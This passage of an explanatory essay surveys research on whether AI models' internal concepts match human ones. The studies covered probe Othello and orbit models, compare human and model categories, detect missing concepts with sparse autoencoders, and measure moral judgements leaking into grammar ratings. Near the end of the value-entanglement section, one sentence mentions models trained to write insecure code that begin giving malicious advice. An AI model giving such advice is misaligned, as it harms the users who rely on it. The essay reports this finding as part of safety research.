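The last column of the table comes from a probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to read a fact from a network's internal activity. The probe recovers the taxi's position from the shortest-route model's activity 91% of the time, so the model contains this information, but its predictions don't consistently depend on it.

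Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them alike only 21% of the time. It also found only 56% of the true differences between sets that left different arrangements possible. These models are several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

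### Boards with the same legal moves

A model might predict well on its original task but generalise badly to a new one. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this. The researchers label each state of a small world 0 or 1 at random, train the model further on 100 labelled examples, and see how it labels new ones. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. If the model organises its knowledge by state, it should usually give two sequences the same label when they lead to the same state, but not consistently when they lead to different states. The method scores these two properties separately, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect.

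They applied it to networks that had learned the board game Othello by predicting moves. The table compares these networks with untrained ones of the same design:

| Network | Treats the same board alike: untrained, trained | Tells different boards apart: untrained, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.71, 0.70 | 0.84, 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30, 0.68 | 0.93, 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.69 |
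| RNN | 0.23, 0.63 | 0.99, 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.68, 0.61 |

Learning to predict moves made all five networks worse at telling boards apart, though for the LSTM the change is within the margin of error. Some of this decline is a trade-off with recognising when different lists of moves lead to the same board. A network that treated every list as unique would tell all boards apart but would never recognise the same board twice. The trade-off does not explain the transformer's result, because the transformer became no better at recognising the same board.

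Vafa and colleagues found that the trained networks were especially likely to mistakenly treat two different Othello boards alike when both allowed exactly the same next moves. When they trained a network to draw the board, its drawing was often wrong but allowed the correct moves. The hospital AI's category "still" comes from the same kind of mistake.

This grouping of boards isn't lumpable, since two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later. A transformer can still predict legal moves throughout a game, because it can access all earlier moves at every step and doesn't have to store the board. The Othello test used only 210 openings, all reorderings of the same ten moves, so it covered a small part of the game.

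### Kepler's variables and Newton's

The same researchers trained a transformer on the simulated orbits of planets in ten million solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which under Newton's law depends on the two masses and the distance between them. It did badly. When they used software to find a formula that matched its predictions, five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. The formulas mean little, because such software returns a formula even when it is fitting noise. But another model, given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, did recover the law.

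Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the data described space. The original experiment had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were neighbours. It never learned this well. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, added noise to the training data to make the predictions more stable, and varied how many past positions the network could use. Then they probed it for two sets of variables. A score of 1 means that a linear formula recovers the variable perfectly:

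| Past positions available | Force on the planet | Shape and direction of its ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network learned Newton's variables when its memory was short and Kepler's when it was long, and its predictions were more accurate with the long memory. The long-memory network had a good world model in Kepler's terms, but a researcher who tested only for force might have concluded that it had none.

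The two sets of variables cut across each other. In this simulation, the sun's pull on a planet depends only on the planet's position. Two planets that pass through the same point at different speeds are therefore subject to the same pull but follow different ellipses. A single planet on an elongated orbit stays on the same ellipse while the pull on it changes. Position and velocity together determine both the pull and the ellipse, so they serve as the shared system.

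A score of 0.9 means that each network still contained most of the information about the other's variables. The experiment was also simpler than the original one, with a single planet and a sun of fixed mass. A probe can find only the variables that someone thinks to look for, and Liu and colleagues knew to try ellipses because Kepler had.

### Birds, furniture and language models

Everyday categories have no exact rules, so researchers compare a model's groupings with people's judgements. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from psychology experiments of the 1970s. They took the internal representations of these items from more than 40 models and clustered them by similarity. They then measured how well the clusters matched the human categories, using a version of mutual information that is 0 for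 chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings.

Every model did better than chance, and the models' best layers averaged about 0.55. Size mattered little. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

The researchers gave each model as many clusters as there were human categories. When two groupings have the same number of groups, neither can simply subdivide the other, so every imperfect match in this study cuts across people's categories. The score measures how much the groupings differ, but not which distinctions a model has merged.

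The models matched people less well within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Shani and colleagues compared such ratings with how close each word was to its category's name inside the model, and for most models the correlation was below 0.2. The test may miss this distinction, since a model could encode typicality somewhere other than in the distance between two words. The researchers did not ask the models which birds are typical. They also had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5, because the method needs access to a model's internal numbers.

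Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress meaning more efficiently than people do but lose nuance. The evidence for this is weaker because they measured the spread of each category by distances inside the model, and the clustering method forms clusters that keep those same distances small. Human categories were therefore likely to look inefficient whatever the model had learned.

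### Lizards among the plants

Vision models do not always keep the distinctions people make. In the odd-one-out task, people and models see three pictures and choose the one that doesn't belong. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely on features such as background colour and texture.

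The underlying study, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), used three kinds of triplet. Some compare broadly different things, some compare members of one category, and some have two pictures from one category and a third from another. The table shows how often models chose the same picture as most people, where guessing would succeed a third of the time:

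| Triplets | Original models | After retraining | Benchmark from agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Members of one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The original models were good at telling one category from another but bad at grouping categories into larger kinds. One image classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, apparently because of their colour, texture or background. It still separated lizards from plants, but gave the difference between animals and plants little weight. Two versions of Google's Gemini did about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better.

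To retrain the models, Muttenthaler and colleagues first built a teacher model. They fitted a linear formula that adjusted the representations of an existing vision model to match human choices, without changing the vision model itself. On a standard set of triplets, the teacher's choices matched people's 61.7% of the time. The highest possible rate was 66.7%, because people disagree with one another. The researchers then used the teacher's choices on a million other images to retrain several models.

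The teacher extracted human-like groupings from the vision model with a linear formula, which is good evidence that the model already encoded most of what people use to group objects. Retrained models were also better at recognising a category from a single example in 32 of 40 comparisons. Bringing a model's groupings closer to people's therefore need not make it less capable, at least for photographs of ordinary objects.

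### Concepts missing from the human list

In the hospital example, the AI lacks a distinction that people make, but trouble can also arise when an AI uses a concept that is missing from people's list. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo et al., 2026) proposes a way to detect such missing concepts. Imagine people who believe that the Earth is flat and describe every place by its distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. They expect one distance to grow as the other shrinks. Because the Earth is round, however, a traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both poles at once. The two concepts seem inconsistent until someone adds depth as a third.

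Two listed concepts and a third, hidden one form a triplet. Each pair in it has a sign, which is + if the two tend to rise together and − if one tends to fall as the other rises. The triplet is frustrated if the product of the three signs is negative. Suppose that patients in pain tend to move, that a paralysing drug reduces movement, and that patients given the drug are more often in pain because they have just had surgery. The sign is + for pain and movement, + for the drug and pain, and − for the drug and movement. A list that included pain and movement but left out the drug would therefore be frustrated.

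Two concepts can correlate negatively with each other and positively with a third without any inconsistency, so Parisini and colleagues go too far in calling this pattern a contradiction. The third concept does mask part of the relation between the other two. If the two have a correlation of −0.2 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the third, their correlation is −0.6 when the third is held fixed.

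The method finds hidden concepts with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The method then compares these features with the listed concepts, giving more weight to differences that change the network's answer. For any single input, this weighting picks out only one direction in the network's activity. Three concepts can't be frustrated along one direction, so the method averages the weighting over many inputs where the network's answer is uncertain.

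In 50 simulations of a flat Earth and 50 of a round Earth, the frustration score was higher for the round Earth. An unweighted version of the score did not reliably separate the two. In 600 artificial datasets, frustration lowered the accuracy of models that could use only the listed concepts to answer. It had no clear effect on models without this restriction, so the task itself had not become harder.

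The researchers then tried two real tasks:

| Task | Listed concepts | Concept left out |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting sarcastic headlines | positive sentiment, negative sentiment | strength of sentiment |
| Telling gulls from terns | white upper body, gull-like shape | solid wing pattern |

In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the two listed ones. The statistical evidence is weak, with a p-value of 0.049 from ten training runs that shared most of their data. The researchers also chose the missing concepts in advance because they fitted the pattern, so the experiments do not show that the method can discover a concept nobody has thought of.

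A single feature in a sparse autoencoder often responds to several unrelated things, as Parisini and colleagues acknowledge. The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary, and a larger dictionary may split a feature that a smaller one keeps whole. A merged or split feature could therefore come from the autoencoder rather than the network under study.

### When moral judgements affect other judgements

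In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) test whether language models distinguish moral goodness from other kinds of goodness. They wrote 17 sentences about good and bad acts, such as donating a kidney or selling fake cancer medicine, and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

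Many models' ratings were not. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, gave a grammar score of −3.8 on a scale from −10 to 10 to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. A sentence about paying for clean water in poor villages got 9.3, despite a small mistake. The table gives correlations for four models:

| Model | Moral ratings with people's moral ratings | Grammar ratings with people's grammar ratings | Grammar ratings with people's moral ratings |
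|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

Moral judgements affected grammar ratings, but grammar did not affect moral ratings. The large closed models showed no such mixing.

A similar experiment put cheap or expensive objects in the background of the same acts and asked models for economic values. Here even GPT-5.4 nano's ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with morality. This result is harder to interpret because a model could reasonably assign economic value to a donated kidney, and because the researchers compared the ratings with shop prices, not with people's answers to the same question.

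The models that mixed moral and grammatical judgements still contained information about grammar, but moral information interfered with its use. Cho and colleagues found a direction in each network's activity that separates good acts from bad ones. When they reversed the activity along this direction in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, its grammar ratings moved closer to people's. This is a crude intervention, and simply removing the direction had not worked reliably.

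Cho and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, that this mixing could help explain a known safety problem, in which a model trained to write insecure code also begins to give malicious advice. If a network represents many kinds of badness in nearly the same way, training it towards one could push it towards the others.

None of these experiments found a model that merges two morally different cases, as the hospital AI does. The closest real case is still Halder and colleagues' classifiers, which labelled people who were awake but paralysed as sedated. Of all the ratings in Cho's study, the moral ones matched people's best, but the sentences describe acts that nearly everyone judges the same way. A model could rate all of them correctly and still miss suffering that leaves no obvious sign.

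### Will capable models share human concepts?

Researchers disagree about whether more capable AI systems will share people's concepts. John Wentworth describes the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. Wentworth, who proved the natural latents theorem with Lorell, expects AI systems to share most human concepts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expects an AI's concepts to be deeply alien, at least where it matters. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view a 10 to 20% chance of being right, and thinks most technical plans for making AI safe would fail if it were right.

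In a reply, Yudkowsky narrows the claim, saying that an AI may well have a concept of electrons because people and AIs predict the same electrons. He thinks concepts about what an agent can do are likely to differ more, and concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind using them are likely to differ most. "Easy to understand" is one example, since what is easy depends on who is trying to understand. He puts human values in this last group too.

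One commenter answers that people's behaviour depends on their values, so an AI that predicts people well should represent those values. This seems right for an AI trained on what people say and do, but not for one that predicts only monitor readings. The commenter does not expect the AI to adopt the values it represents.

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that AI systems will share our concepts of perceptible things such as dogs and chairs, since there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use. It predicts alien concepts in physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing old concepts with more useful ones. It also predicts them in specialised activities, because nobody needs the concept of a pawn before someone invents chess. People sometimes revise everyday concepts too, though, as when biologists stopped classifying whales as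 fish.

The experiments give each side some support. All the models that Shani and colleagues tested recovered much of the human grouping. But the models learned from text that people wrote using human categories, so their agreement shows little about what an AI would learn from cameras and other sensors alone. Larger models did not agree with people more than smaller ones did, although clusters of single words may be too crude to reveal such a trend.

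Some results are evidence against strong convergence. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that vision models trained for different purposes represented the same images quite differently until retraining brought them closer together. In physics, where Yudkowsky expects the most agreement, Liu and colleagues found that changing only how much of the past a network could use changed whether it best encoded Kepler's variables or Newton's.

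Wentworth's main worry is that a translation between the two sets of concepts, even if it exists, could be so long in the AI's terms that nobody could specify it precisely enough. The measurements are fairly encouraging on this point. A linear formula was enough to recover a taxi's position, an orbit's ellipse and most of the way people group objects. The moral direction that Cho and colleagues computed from 96 sentences also tracked people's ratings of 464 other scenarios. These translations are short, but researchers have checked them mostly on ordinary cases, in models much weaker than the ones that worry Yudkowsky.
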